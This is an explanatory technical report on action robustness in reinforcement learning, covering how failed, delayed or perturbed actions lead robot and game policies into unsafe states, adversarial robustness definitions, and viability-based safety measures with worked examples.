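# Action robustness of reinforcement learning policies: how failed or perturbed actions lead to unsafe states

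## How a chosen action can differ from the executed one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Programs trained this way control walking robots and robot arms, and play video games. Action robustness is how well such a program still does its task, and above all avoids unsafe states, when its actions do not take effect as chosen. For example, a weakened motor or a lost radio message can make the machine do something other than what the program chose.

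*Cliff Walking*, a small game in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, illustrates most of the terms used here. The player crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, with a cliff along the bottom row between them. The program that picks the moves is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. The player's current cell is the *state*, and the *actions* are up, right, down and left. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which is −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for a step into the cliff, which also returns the player to the start. An *episode* is one run from the start until the player reaches the goal, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, though many papers give later rewards less weight. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it chooses. Training adjusts the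 policy until its average return is high.

A task of this form is a *Markov decision process* if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. The outcome may be random. The probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ is usually written P(s′ | s, a). In the basic cliff game, every such probability is one or zero because the player always goes where the agent sends it.

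The quickest safe route takes thirteen steps and earns a return of −13. An agent that steps off the cliff at once, lands back at the start and then follows this route earns −113, the same as an agent that wanders for 113 steps without falling. The return alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent fell, yet much of the research on faulty actions reports only returns. Measuring safety requires counting violations separately. An *unsafe state* is a state the agent must never enter, here the cliff, and a *violation* is the event of entering it.

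### Execution faults and their causes

In standard textbook notation, a stands for both the action the policy outputs and the action the environment receives. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty test tasks, separates these. The policy outputs a chosen action, a module called the action-disruptor turns it into an executed action, and the next state follows from the executed action. Here, a(t) is the chosen action at step t and e(t) is the executed action. A *failed action* is an executed action that replaces the chosen one. A *perturbed action* is the chosen action plus a bounded deviation. *Disturbance* covers both. In the table, an actuator is the motor or valve that turns a command into motion.

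| Fault | Executed action e(t) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | no input, or zero | failed |
| Delayed | a(t − d), chosen d steps earlier | failed |
| Repeated | e(t − 1), whatever the machine did last | failed |
| Replaced | some other action b | failed |
| Noisy | a(t) plus a random deviation | perturbed |
| Wrongly scaled | k · a(t), with a factor k for each motor | perturbed |
| Stuck actuator | one component fixed, whatever the command | failed, in that component |

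Actions are often dropped, repeated or replaced because a wireless link loses a command between the controller and the actuator. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) covers two simple fallbacks with a single rule that has a factor φ for each input. At φ = 0 the actuator applies no input, and at φ = 1 it holds the last one. Either can be unsafe, since applying no input can stop a car from braking and holding the last input can keep it turning for too long. In the scheme of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Scheduling in Distributed Networked Control* (2021), the controller sends each command together with predictions of the next few, and the actuator stores them. After a loss, it applies the stored prediction for that time step. This prediction is based on older information. It is close to the right command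 if the system behaved as predicted, but may be far off otherwise.

An attacker can also replace the chosen action. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who manipulates the actuators of a self-driving car while the policy itself stays harmless.

Atari games are deterministic, so a program trained on them can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed "sticky actions", which give the game a fixed chance at every step of executing the previous action again instead of the new one. *First return, then explore* (2020) puts that chance at 25 percent. In one game, set on a pyramid, a repeated move near the edge can carry the player off it. A policy that allows for such repeats can guard against the fall by switching to "do nothing"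 before the player lands on the edge.

Delay comes mostly from slow computation. Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, usually a batch of actions at a time. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) needs 80 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to compute a batch. In that time, a robot that takes a new command every 20 milliseconds moves on by four steps, unless it stands still and waits. *VLASH* (2025) explains that if the robot does not wait, K actions planned for the steps from t to t + K run from t + Δ to t + Δ + K, where Δ is the delay in steps, in a scene that has since changed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* partly fixes this by having the robot continue the old batch during the computation and then enter the new batch at the point that matches the current time. The actions then run on schedule, but they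 are still based on an old camera image.

Noise arises because no motor delivers exactly the torque (turning force) that a command specifies. Scaling errors are more varied. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) multiplies each joint's command by a health value between 0 and 1, so a joint at 0.6 produces 60 percent of the commanded torque. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) gives each joint torque an error proportional to its size and draws the proportions once per episode. Even its "random" condition therefore resembles a robot with badly calibrated motors more than one with jittery motors.

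A scaling error can also come from a configuration file, even when the hardware works correctly. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, studied robot policies whose raw output is a number on a normalised scale. A table of statistics converts this number into a physical movement, and a key selects the table. If the correct table spans 0 to 4 centimetres, an output of 0.75 means 3 centimetres, but a table spanning 0 to 8 centimetres makes it 6. Tai replayed recorded demonstrations of simulated manipulation tasks using the key for a related dataset, and successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28. When Tai changed the statistics in stages from the correct table's values to the wrong table's, the replays succeeded 28, 17, 7, 0 and 2 times. The replays used fixed action sequences, so a running policy, which can correct the arm's course, might do better. The experiment also counted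 completed tasks, not safety violations.

Hardware can also fail outright. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini et al., 2026) distinguishes a locked joint, held in place by broken gears or a jammed transmission, from a joint that has lost power and swings freely under load. On a four-legged robot, a leg with a locked knee can still act as a rigid support, but a leg with an unpowered knee gives way.

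Simulations do not always distinguish a joint that goes limp from one that holds a fixed angle. Many walking policies choose target angles, which a separate low-level controller converts into torques. Gravina and colleagues scale the torque after that conversion, so a factor of zero leaves the joint limp. Zhang and colleagues, on their legged robots, scale the target before the conversion, so a factor of zero moves the joint to its default angle and holds it there with full strength. In both cases the joint no longer follows the policy's commands, but a policy that copes with one failure may well fall over with the other.

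A policy that is robust to one type of action perturbation is not necessarily robust to another. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) deals with scaling errors that stay constant through an episode. Its stated limitations include delay and saturation, which occurs when a motor reaches its limit and a stronger command has no effect. The method would have to be reformulated to handle either, because delay changes when an action takes effect and saturation does not multiply the action by a constant.

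### Wrong observations and changed dynamics

Faults can also occur outside execution. Gu and colleagues have separate modules for faulty observations and for changes in the environment, and the cliff game shows how these differ from execution faults. In an observation fault, a sensor might report that the player is one row higher than it is. The policy picks a good move for the reported cell and the player makes that move, but it is wrong for the player's actual cell. The dynamics, meaning the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), change if the ground has iced over since training. The policy sees the right cell and the player makes the chosen move, but slides two cells instead of one. In an execution fault, the observation is correct and the dynamics are unchanged, but the move that takes place is not the one the agent chose.

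Wrong observations and failed actions call for different remedies. Ayabe and colleagues point out that the usual defence against wrong observations is to make the policy insensitive to small changes in its input. This does not help when a command goes wrong after the policy has issued it. However, an agent whose action has just failed can still observe the state it has reached and respond at the next step, provided that state is not already unsafe.

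*Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller whose communication network can lose messages both to its actuators and from its sensors. Losing a message to the actuators drops the chosen action, while losing one from the sensors leaves the policy to choose without fresh information.

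Delay is harder to classify because it can be treated as a problem with either the observation or the action. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compares four remedies at delays of up to twenty steps and describes the problem as stale observations. *VLASH* describes it as actions that run later than planned. Both descriptions fit the same delay. If it lasts 80 milliseconds, the action runs 80 milliseconds late and is based on an observation that is 80 milliseconds old.

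Changed actions are even harder to distinguish from changed dynamics. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, treat a sudden push on a robot as a replaced action and a constant force as a deviation added to every action. A robot that is heavier than in training can be treated as if a force were working against it. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats worn tyres and wrong brake pressure as changes to the action, and Ayabe and colleagues do the same with mismatched friction. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a player on slippery ice does not always move in the intended direction, which one can describe as either a property of the ice or a substituted move.

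A line of algebra shows why both descriptions work. Suppose that in state s, with probability α, some action b replaces the chosen action a. The chance of arriving in state s′ is then

(1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · P(s′ | s, b).

This is an ordinary transition probability, as if the agent were in a slightly different environment where every action worked as chosen. The agent cannot tell from the states it visits whether a command was lost or the floor gave way. More generally, Tessler and colleagues prove that planning for replaced actions, as they define the problem, is a special case of planning for an environment with uncertain dynamics.

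The translation does not always work in the other direction, because some disturbances have no equivalent action. A wheeled robot that can only drive forwards and backwards cannot reproduce the effect of a gust from the side, and no move in the cliff game covers two cells, as the slide on the ice above does. Zhang and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep the categories separate. They argue that a weakened motor differs from a mild change in dynamics because it affects particular joints, and a policy that can estimate which ones can rely more on the others. For safety, a workable rule is to call something a disturbance if an action available to the agent would have had the same effect, so a push counts if the robot's own motors could have produced the same motion.

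### A ten-step walk beside a drop

Gymnasium's cliff game has a slippery option, off by default, that sometimes moves the player at right angles to the intended direction. An even simpler walk is enough for the example here.

An agent walks for ten steps beside a drop. It can move up, down, left or right, and moving down takes it towards the drop. Under the *edge* policy, the agent starts in the row next to the drop and chooses right at every step. Under the *inner* policy, it starts one row further away and chooses right unless it is in the row next to the drop, where it chooses up.

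When an action fails, the agent moves one row towards the drop, whatever action it chose. The cause could be a gust of wind or a leg that gives way, but both count as a replaced action because down is one of the four actions. An agent in the row next to the drop falls, which is a violation. An agent one row further away ends up next to the drop, where it can still see its position and try to step back up.

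As long as no action fails, the inner policy's extra instruction is never used. Under either policy, the agent moves right ten times, covers ten cells and never falls, however many episodes are run. In the full cliff game, a route along the edge earns a return of −13, while a route one row higher earns −15 because it takes two more steps. The return would therefore distinguish the two routes, but the edge route would score better. In the ten-step walk, each policy starts in its own row, so this difference disappears, and telling the policies apart requires a measure other than the return.

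## What it means for a policy to be robust to failed or perturbed actions

The edge policy and the inner policy of the ten-step walk do equally well until an action fails. Comparing them when actions fail requires deciding which failures can happen, how often, and what counts as coping with them. Tessler and colleagues gave two definitions of action robustness in 2019 that later papers still use. Both involve a *worst-case adversary*, an imagined opponent that picks the most harmful disturbance within a stated limit. A policy's average return under any other disturbance within that limit, including ordinary wear and noise, is at least as high as its average return under the worst one.

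### Replaced actions and blended actions

In the *probabilistic* definition, the agent's policy π and the adversary's policy μ each propose an action at every step. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how often the adversary's action replaces the agent's. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, the executed action follows the mixed policy

(1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · μ(a | s).

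The robust value of π is its expected return against the adversary that does the most damage:

V(π) = min over μ of E[r(0) + γ · r(1) + γ² · r(2) + …].

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, E is the average over all chance events, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The optimal robust policy has the highest V(π). When α = 0, the adversary never acts, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

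Suppose a robot at a fork chooses either a ledge or a corridor, and on the next step chooses to move forward or sideways. Moving forward earns 10 on the ledge and 8 in the corridor. Moving sideways earns −100 on the ledge, where the robot falls, and 0 in the corridor, where it bumps into a wall. There are no other rewards and no discounting. Without disturbances, the ledge is better because the robot can earn 10 there instead of 8.

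Let α be 0.1. The adversary substitutes the sideways move one time in ten, so being on the ledge is worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−100) = −1, and being in the corridor is worth 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 0 = 7.2. The adversary can also act at the fork and send the robot onto the ledge. Choosing the corridor therefore has an expected value of 0.9 · 7.2 + 0.1 · (−1) = 6.38, and choosing the ledge has an expected value of −1. The corridor becomes the better choice once α exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent.

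In the *noisy* definition, the adversary interferes a little at every step. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the executed action is

e = (1 − α) · a + α · b.

Averaging the agent's action with the adversary's only works for actions such as steering angles or torques, not in the cliff game, which has no move halfway between up and left. Suppose a steering command runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and α is again 0.1. If the agent chooses 0.5 and the adversary −1, the car executes 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.35. The adversary can weaken the strongest commands most. It can reduce full right from 1 to 0.8, so a manoeuvre that needs full strength may fail. In a common variant, used for example in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary adds a bounded deviation to the chosen action.

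For the same a, b and α, both definitions give the same executed action on average, but the consequences can be very different. In the steering example above, the probabilistic adversary changes the command from 0.5 to −1 on a tenth of steps, while the noisy adversary changes it to 0.35 on every step. If the car leaves the road whenever the executed command is below 0, it does so on a tenth of steps in the probabilistic case and never in the noisy one. If it leaves the road whenever the command is below 0.4, it still does so on a tenth of steps in the probabilistic case, but on every step in the noisy one.

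The appropriate definition depends on the fault. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, mention a patient who forgets or refuses a medicine, which amounts to a replaced action. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for optimising public policy in simulated populations, uses the noisy definition for people who break a lockdown or refuse a vaccine. A blend is reasonable there because a rule that a tenth of the population ignores still works partially every day, rather than failing completely on one day in ten.

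### Why the best policy may have to be random

A policy is *deterministic* if it always chooses the same action in the same state, and *randomised* if it samples its action from a probability distribution. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Tessler and colleagues prove that this remains true under the probabilistic definition, but not always under the noisy one.

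To see why, let Q(s, a) be the expected return if action a takes effect in state s and both sides play optimally afterwards. Under the probabilistic definition, the best robust value of a state is

V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

The agent's choice appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second. Whenever the adversary's action takes effect, the agent's is discarded, so neither side gains by predicting the other's action. The agent should take the action with the highest Q-value, because sometimes choosing other actions would only lower the average. The order in which the two sides commit to their policies also makes no difference.

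The formula also implies that the risk of the current action failing does not affect the agent's choice, because the risk and the damage are the same whatever it picks. Robustness comes entirely from accounting for failures at later steps. At the fork, the ledge has a low Q because the adversary may interfere once the robot is on it.

Under the noisy definition the two actions interact. The proof uses a game with a single state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. One can picture a car that has to pass a post on either side. The action is its sideways position, the post is at 0, and the reward grows with the distance from it. Let α be 0.25. If the car always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, the executed position is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. Always choosing −1 gives the same result on the other side. If the car instead tosses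 a coin between 1 and −1, the average reward for an adversary action b is

½ · (0.75 + 0.25b)² + ½ · (−0.75 + 0.25b)² = 0.5625 + 0.0625b².

This is never below 0.5625, so choosing by coin toss more than doubles the guaranteed reward. When α is at least one half, the adversary can cancel any fixed choice and keep the reward at zero, but a coin toss still guarantees (1 − α)².

The coin toss helps only if the adversary knows the policy but not the outcome. An attacker who reads each command before altering it could always pull the car back to 0.5. A worn motor, by contrast, does not adapt to the policy. If its disturbances follow fixed probabilities, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and some deterministic policy is optimal. The result therefore matters less for hardware faults than it may seem. Tessler and colleagues train deterministic policies under both definitions in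 their experiments, though they note that this is suboptimal in theory for the noisy one.

### The link to robust planning, and learning from limited data

Planning for replaced actions is a special case of planning for uncertain dynamics. In the general problem, called a *robust Markov decision process*, the true transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Under the probabilistic definition, the set contains the mixed transition probabilities for every possible adversary, and the rewards are mixed in the same way.

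A designer only has to specify a single number, α, instead of a set such as a range of masses and friction levels, which is a practical advantage. However, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not cover every kind of worst-case disturbance. It leaves out changes that no available action could have caused, such as the sideways gust described earlier.

All of this assumes that the normal dynamics and rewards are known. Liu and colleagues study how many episodes an agent needs when it has to learn them. Their setting has S states, A actions, episodes of H steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm trains in a simulator and, with probability α, replaces the agent's action with a harmful one. After each episode, it updates its model of the environment and computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the return. The agent plans with the optimistic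 estimate and the simulated adversary with the pessimistic one.

With a high probability that the user sets in advance, the resulting policy has a worst-case return within ε of the best possible. For small ε, the number of episodes this takes grows in proportion to

S · A · H³ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this by more than such factors, and general methods for two-player games need more episodes by a factor of A or H². The pessimistic estimate is also useful by itself, because with high probability the policy's worst-case return is no lower.

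The guarantee is strong but practical only for small problems. The cliff game has 48 cells and four actions, so if an episode lasts 20 steps, S · A · H³ is about 1.5 million before dividing by ε². A robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states, so the formula does not apply to it directly.

### Judging one policy and finding the best one

Tessler and colleagues call a policy robust if it maximises reward under a bad or even adversarial model. Only the optimal policy is robust in this sense. Someone deciding whether to deploy a trained robot instead needs to know how its particular policy performs under such a model.

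Liu and colleagues give a separate equation for each problem. For a fixed policy π, the robust value of a state is

V_π(s) = (1 − α) · (average of Q_π(s, a) over the actions π chooses) + α · min over b of Q_π(s, b).

The average replaces the maximum in the earlier formula, and Q_π is calculated for an agent that keeps following π afterwards, even if another policy would be better. At the fork with α = 0.1, this gives −1 for the policy that takes the ledge and 6.38 for the policy that takes the corridor.

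An optimal policy is not necessarily a good one. If the corridor is closed, for example, taking the ledge is optimal even though its value is −1. A policy can also be good enough to use without being optimal.

Another common measure of robustness is how much return a policy loses under disturbance. The ledge policy loses 11 points, from 10 to −1, and the corridor policy loses 1.62, from 8 to 6.38. The corridor policy is better by both this measure and robust value, but the two can rank policies differently, because a policy that earns nothing with or without disturbances has zero loss.

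### Keeping the return and staying safe

None of these formulas has a separate term for unsafe states. The fall from the ledge affects them only through its reward of −100. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) explicitly distinguish maintaining a high return from avoiding failure states. Earlier studies had shown that rewarding a policy during training for varying its choices preserves a high return when rewards or dynamics change. Massiani and colleagues ask whether this technique also keeps the agent out of failure states when its actions become noisier.

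An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two warehouse robots earn 100 points for each completed run and lose 5 if they enter an area where people walk. When a command fails, Robot A keeps driving, while Robot B stops until it has confirmed its position and loses points for the delay. Each robot goes through a *clean test*, without disturbances, and a *disturbed test*, in which the tester makes some commands fail.

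| Robot | Test | Runs with a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 1% | 99.95 |
| A | disturbed | 20% | 99.00 |
| B | clean | 1% | 99.95 |
| B | disturbed | 1% | 59.95 |

When their actions fail or are perturbed, robot A loses less than one percent of its return but its safety violations increase twentyfold, while robot B loses 40 percent of its return and remains exactly as safe as before. If a paper reported only returns, A would appear to be the robust one.

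A larger penalty would make the return more sensitive to violations. As in the cliff game, though, the return alone would still not show whether a robot lost points through violations or delay.

The theorems above do carry over to safety if one changes the reward. Suppose an episode ends at the first violation, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the last step without one. The undiscounted expected return is then the probability of a safe episode, and an ε of 0.01 in the result of Liu and colleagues means one percentage point. The reward no longer measures the task, though, and the agent still commits violations in the simulator while it learns. With this change there are four quantities that a paper might mean by robustness:

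| | Return | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A given policy | its lowest expected return against any allowed adversary | its highest violation probability against any allowed adversary |
| The best policy | the policy for which that lowest return is highest | the policy for which that highest probability is lowest |

The adversary that minimises the return does not always cause the most violations. Suppose the car that tosses a coin to choose which side of the post to pass, with α still at 0.25, hits the post whenever it comes within 0.6 of the centre. To minimise the reward, the adversary chooses 0. The car then passes at 0.75 on one side or the other, gets a reward of 0.5625 and never hits the post, so a test against this adversary would find no violations. If the adversary chooses −1 instead, the car ends up at either 0.5 or −1. Its average reward rises to 0.625, but it hits the post half the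 time.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, use two adversaries, one that attacks the return and one that attacks safety. They measure safety with a function that is zero or positive wherever the system meets its safety limits, and score a run by the lowest value it reaches. Later good steps can't raise that minimum, although they can make up for a bad step in the return, which is a sum. They argue that earlier work on robust reinforcement learning covered only attacks on the return, while work on safe reinforcement learning rarely considered disturbances. In one of their test tasks, a cart has to keep a pole upright while the adversary pushes the cart with up to half the agent's maximum force. This counts as a perturbed action because the agent could produce the same push.

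A stricter standard requires violations to be impossible, not just rare. Under the noisy definition, whether a policy meets this standard depends on α, because every executed action may be harmless if α is small enough. Under the probabilistic definition, the result is the same for any α strictly between zero and one, because any combination of failures is possible. Even at α = 0.001, every action in an episode could fail. A policy therefore meets the standard only if it stays safe under every combination of failures, so the probability of a violation is usually a more informative measure.

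Measuring safety alone is also not enough, because a policy can avoid failure without performing its task. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot without noise, then added a random deviation to its actions and counted the episodes, out of 100, in which it avoided failure. When training encouraged varied actions more strongly, it produced two kinds of robust policy. One hopped forward as intended, while the other stood still, which the paper describes as arguably the most robust behaviour, and collected the reward for staying upright. Standing still would score better on violations, and only a measure of task performance would show that the robot no longer hops forward.

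### The trembling hand

Game theorists have a similar idea, the *trembling hand*, in which a player means to make one move but occasionally makes another. The economist Reinhard Selten used it to rule out implausible solutions of games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every player makes every possible move with at least some small probability, as that minimum shrinks to zero (definition restated in Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games*).

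In their example, one warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees this and decides whether to patrol. If the second robot patrols only after a quick move, the first robot earns 2 at either speed. But if the second robot sometimes errs, with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, moving quickly earns 2 + 2ε and moving slowly earns 2 − ε′. Moving quickly is then better however rare the mistakes are, which rules out moving slowly as a solution.

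Selten lets the probability of error go to zero, whereas action robustness is about errors that continue at a given rate. The robot at the fork shows that this difference can change which choice is best. The ledge is best at every α below about 0.02, and therefore also in the limit as α goes to zero, but it is a bad choice at α = 0.1.

In *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) keep the error probabilities fixed, which brings the idea much closer to action robustness. Their agent pursues a goal stated in a logic for sequences of events, such as building an arch from blocks. It may intend to move one block but instruct the move of another. In their model, the mistake is in the agent's instruction, which the environment carries out correctly. By contrast, in the faults described earlier, such as a lost message or a weak motor, the agent gives the right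 command and something goes wrong afterwards.

This difference does not affect planning in a deterministic environment. Yu and colleagues prove that the agent's errors can be included in the transition probabilities, just as replaced actions can. A motor that confused the actions at the same rates as the agent would produce the same transition probabilities, so the best plan and its chance of success would also be the same.

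The assumptions about how errors arise matter more than who makes them. Yu and colleagues allow the error rate to depend on the action, and suggest that an instruction to do nothing never fails. Suppose moving is worth 10, waiting is worth 8, and the worst available action is worth −20. If every action has a 10 percent chance of turning into the worst one, moving is worth 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7 and waiting is worth 0.9 · 8 − 2 = 5.2, so the agent should move. If waiting never fails, it is worth 8, and the agent should wait. The agent can now reduce its risk of error by choosing a different action, which is impossible under the probabilistic definition with a constant α. The same would be true if the errors came from the motor.

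The source of an error matters when it affects what the agent knows. A robot that tracks its position by counting its steps will misjudge where it is if a motor skips one undetected, but not if the robot itself picks the wrong step and records it correctly. Whether an agent accounts for its own random moves also affects what it learns. Massiani and colleagues recall a well-known textbook result on the cliff game, in which the agent occasionally moves at random during training to explore. SARSA, which takes its future random moves into account, learns to stay away from the edge. Q-learning, which calculates as if all its later moves will be the best ones, learns the route along the edge.

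In that experiment the agent makes the random moves itself and records the moves it actually made. Suppose instead that a faulty motor made the same random moves while Q-learning recorded only the moves it had chosen. In its records, a move to the right would then sometimes end in the cliff, as if the ground were slippery. With enough training, Q-learning would also learn to keep away from the edge, provided such slips were frequent enough that the path along the edge earned less reward on average than a longer, safer path.

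## Unsafe states, unavoidable failure and the number of safe actions left

In the cliff game, a player next to the cliff can always walk away from it, but many machines cannot always move away from danger because they have momentum. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled too badly to recover but is not yet on the ground. If lying on the ground is the unsafe state, the robot is still in a safe state, but a violation will follow whatever it does. An agent can therefore make up for a failed action only if the resulting state still leaves some way of avoiding violations.

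### Viable states and viable actions

A state is *viable* if some policy starting there never reaches an unsafe state. The set of viable states is the *viability kernel*. In a viable state, an action is viable if it leads to a viable state. We assume for now that each action has a single, certain outcome.

Terminology varies between papers. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a safe state that is not viable *irrecoverable*. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term in its title for states in which a robot will hit an obstacle whatever path it takes. Eisele and colleagues warn that "safe states" has two meanings. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), for example, it covers only viable states. In this report, a safe state is any state that is not unsafe, so a safe state can be irrecoverable.

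Massiani and colleagues define a *critical pair* as a viable state together with an action that is not viable. Every trajectory that goes from a viable state to a violation contains exactly one critical pair, because an agent that has left the viability kernel cannot return to it before the violation. The critical action may come long before the violation.

### Finding the viable actions by trimming

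Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compute the viability kernel with an algorithm that starts from too many state-action pairs and trims them:

1. Take all pairs that do not lead straight to an unsafe state.
2. List the states that still have at least one pair.
3. Delete every pair whose next state is not on the list.
4. Make the list again. If it has changed, go back to step 3. If not, stop.

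Suppose a boat is on a river above a waterfall. Position 1 is the furthest upstream, position 4 is just above the falls, and position 5, over the falls, is the unsafe state. The current gets stronger towards the falls. The table gives the next position for each action.

| Position | Row hard | Row gently | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

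Eight pairs do not lead straight to position 5: all three actions in positions 1 and 2, and both kinds of rowing in position 3. The first list of states is therefore 1, 2 and 3. Position 4 is not on it, so the algorithm deletes the three pairs that lead there, which are drifting in position 2 and both kinds of rowing in position 3. This leaves position 3 with no pairs, so the list shrinks to 1 and 2. In the next pass, the algorithm deletes rowing gently in position 2, because it leads to position 3. The list stays the same, so the algorithm stops.

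Positions 1 and 2 are viable. All three actions are viable in position 1, but only rowing hard is viable in position 2. The critical pairs are position 2 with rowing gently and position 2 with drifting. Neither takes the boat over the falls in one step, so checking only the next step would miss both.

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state *k-irrecoverable* if a violation will follow within k steps whatever the agent does. Position 4 is 1-irrecoverable and position 3 is 2-irrecoverable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that k has an upper limit, so a planner with a perfect model can recognise every irrecoverable state by looking that many steps ahead, which means two steps on the river.

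Heim and Spröwitz applied the algorithm to two simple models of running, in which a body bounces on a springy leg. The state is the height of the body at the top of a hop, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. A violation occurs when the body hits the ground or reverses direction. One model's leg is a straight spring, and the other's has a spring in its knee. The two models have the same viability kernel, but the leg with the knee has 36 percent more viable state-action pairs.

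This difference matters when the landing angle is inaccurate. To allow for errors up to a given size, Heim and Spröwitz keep an action only if every action within that distance of it is viable and leads to a state where the agent can again find such an action. No state has such an action once the error can exceed 10.75 degrees with the straight leg, or 20 degrees with the knee. Comparing only the viable states would have shown no difference between the legs. The 10.75 and 20 degree limits are the best any policy could achieve with each leg, so a poor policy could still fall over even with the knee.

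The main obstacle to using the algorithm more widely is the amount of computation it needs. The running models need only one number for the state and one for the action, and Heim and Spröwitz used a grid of 800 by 800, or 640,000 state-action pairs. A cart balancing a pole needs four numbers for the state and one for the action, so an equally fine grid would have over 300 trillion pairs. For some classes of system, approximate methods can handle six to ten dimensions.

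Correcting one particular policy takes less information. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, replace each action of a given policy with the nearest viable one. This requires ruling out only the unviable actions at least as close to the policy's choice as the nearest viable action. That paper uses "critical set" to mean only these actions. In a simulation of a hovering craft, their program learned a set of permitted actions from 196 samples, four of which ended in failure. The set was 43 percent smaller than the true viable set, yet the corrected actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2 percent of the action range on average.

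Action robustness requires the broader definition, because a fault can replace the policy's choice with any other action. The narrower set is empty in every state where the policy's own choice is viable, even if all the other actions there are fatal.

### Counting the viable actions

The *safety measure* of a state s, written Λ(s), is the number of viable actions in it. For continuous actions such as steering angles, it is the length, area or volume that the viable actions occupy. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, introduced it together with a version for state-action pairs,

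Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. On the river, Λ is 3 in position 1, 1 in position 2 and 0 everywhere else. In position 1, rowing has a Λ_Q of 3 and drifting has a Λ_Q of 1. Both are viable, but a boat that drifts to position 2 has to row hard at every step from then on.

In the ten-step walk beside a drop, three of the four actions are viable in the edge row, because only moving down leads to a fall. All four are viable in the inner row, where moving down leads to the edge row. Choosing right therefore has a Λ_Q of 3 under the edge policy and 4 under the inner policy. This safety measure distinguishes the two policies even when no action fails, which the return could not do. It also helps explain why rewarding an agent for varied choices can teach it to stay away from a cliff.

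Heim and colleagues suggest permitting only actions whose Λ_Q is above some threshold, and write that the agent can then stay above the threshold indefinitely. This is true for a threshold of zero but not in general. For example, a state might have three viable actions that all lead to states with only one, so an agent starting from that state could not keep more than one viable action available. One remedy is to treat every state at or below the threshold as unsafe and run the trimming algorithm again.

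A program can also learn the measure by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics. Heim and colleagues assign a state-action pair the value 0 if it leads to failure, and otherwise the current estimate of Λ in the next state. A statistical model extends these values to untried pairs. For a simulated spaceship with continuous thrust, the estimate was nearly correct after 250 samples, 8 percent of which were failures. The method does not guarantee safety until the estimate has converged, so Heim and colleagues recommend it for machines whose failures are costly but not critical.

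### The distance to the nearest failing action

The safety measure describes a state, not the action that the policy chooses there. For small deviations, the choice of action matters too. Tai defines the *local margin* of an action a in state s as

m(s, a) = inf over b in F(s) of ‖b − a‖,

where F(s) is the set of failing actions in that state. In words, it is the distance from the chosen action to the nearest one that fails. Tai also counts actions that ruin the task as failing. To measure safety alone, F(s) should contain only the actions that are not viable.

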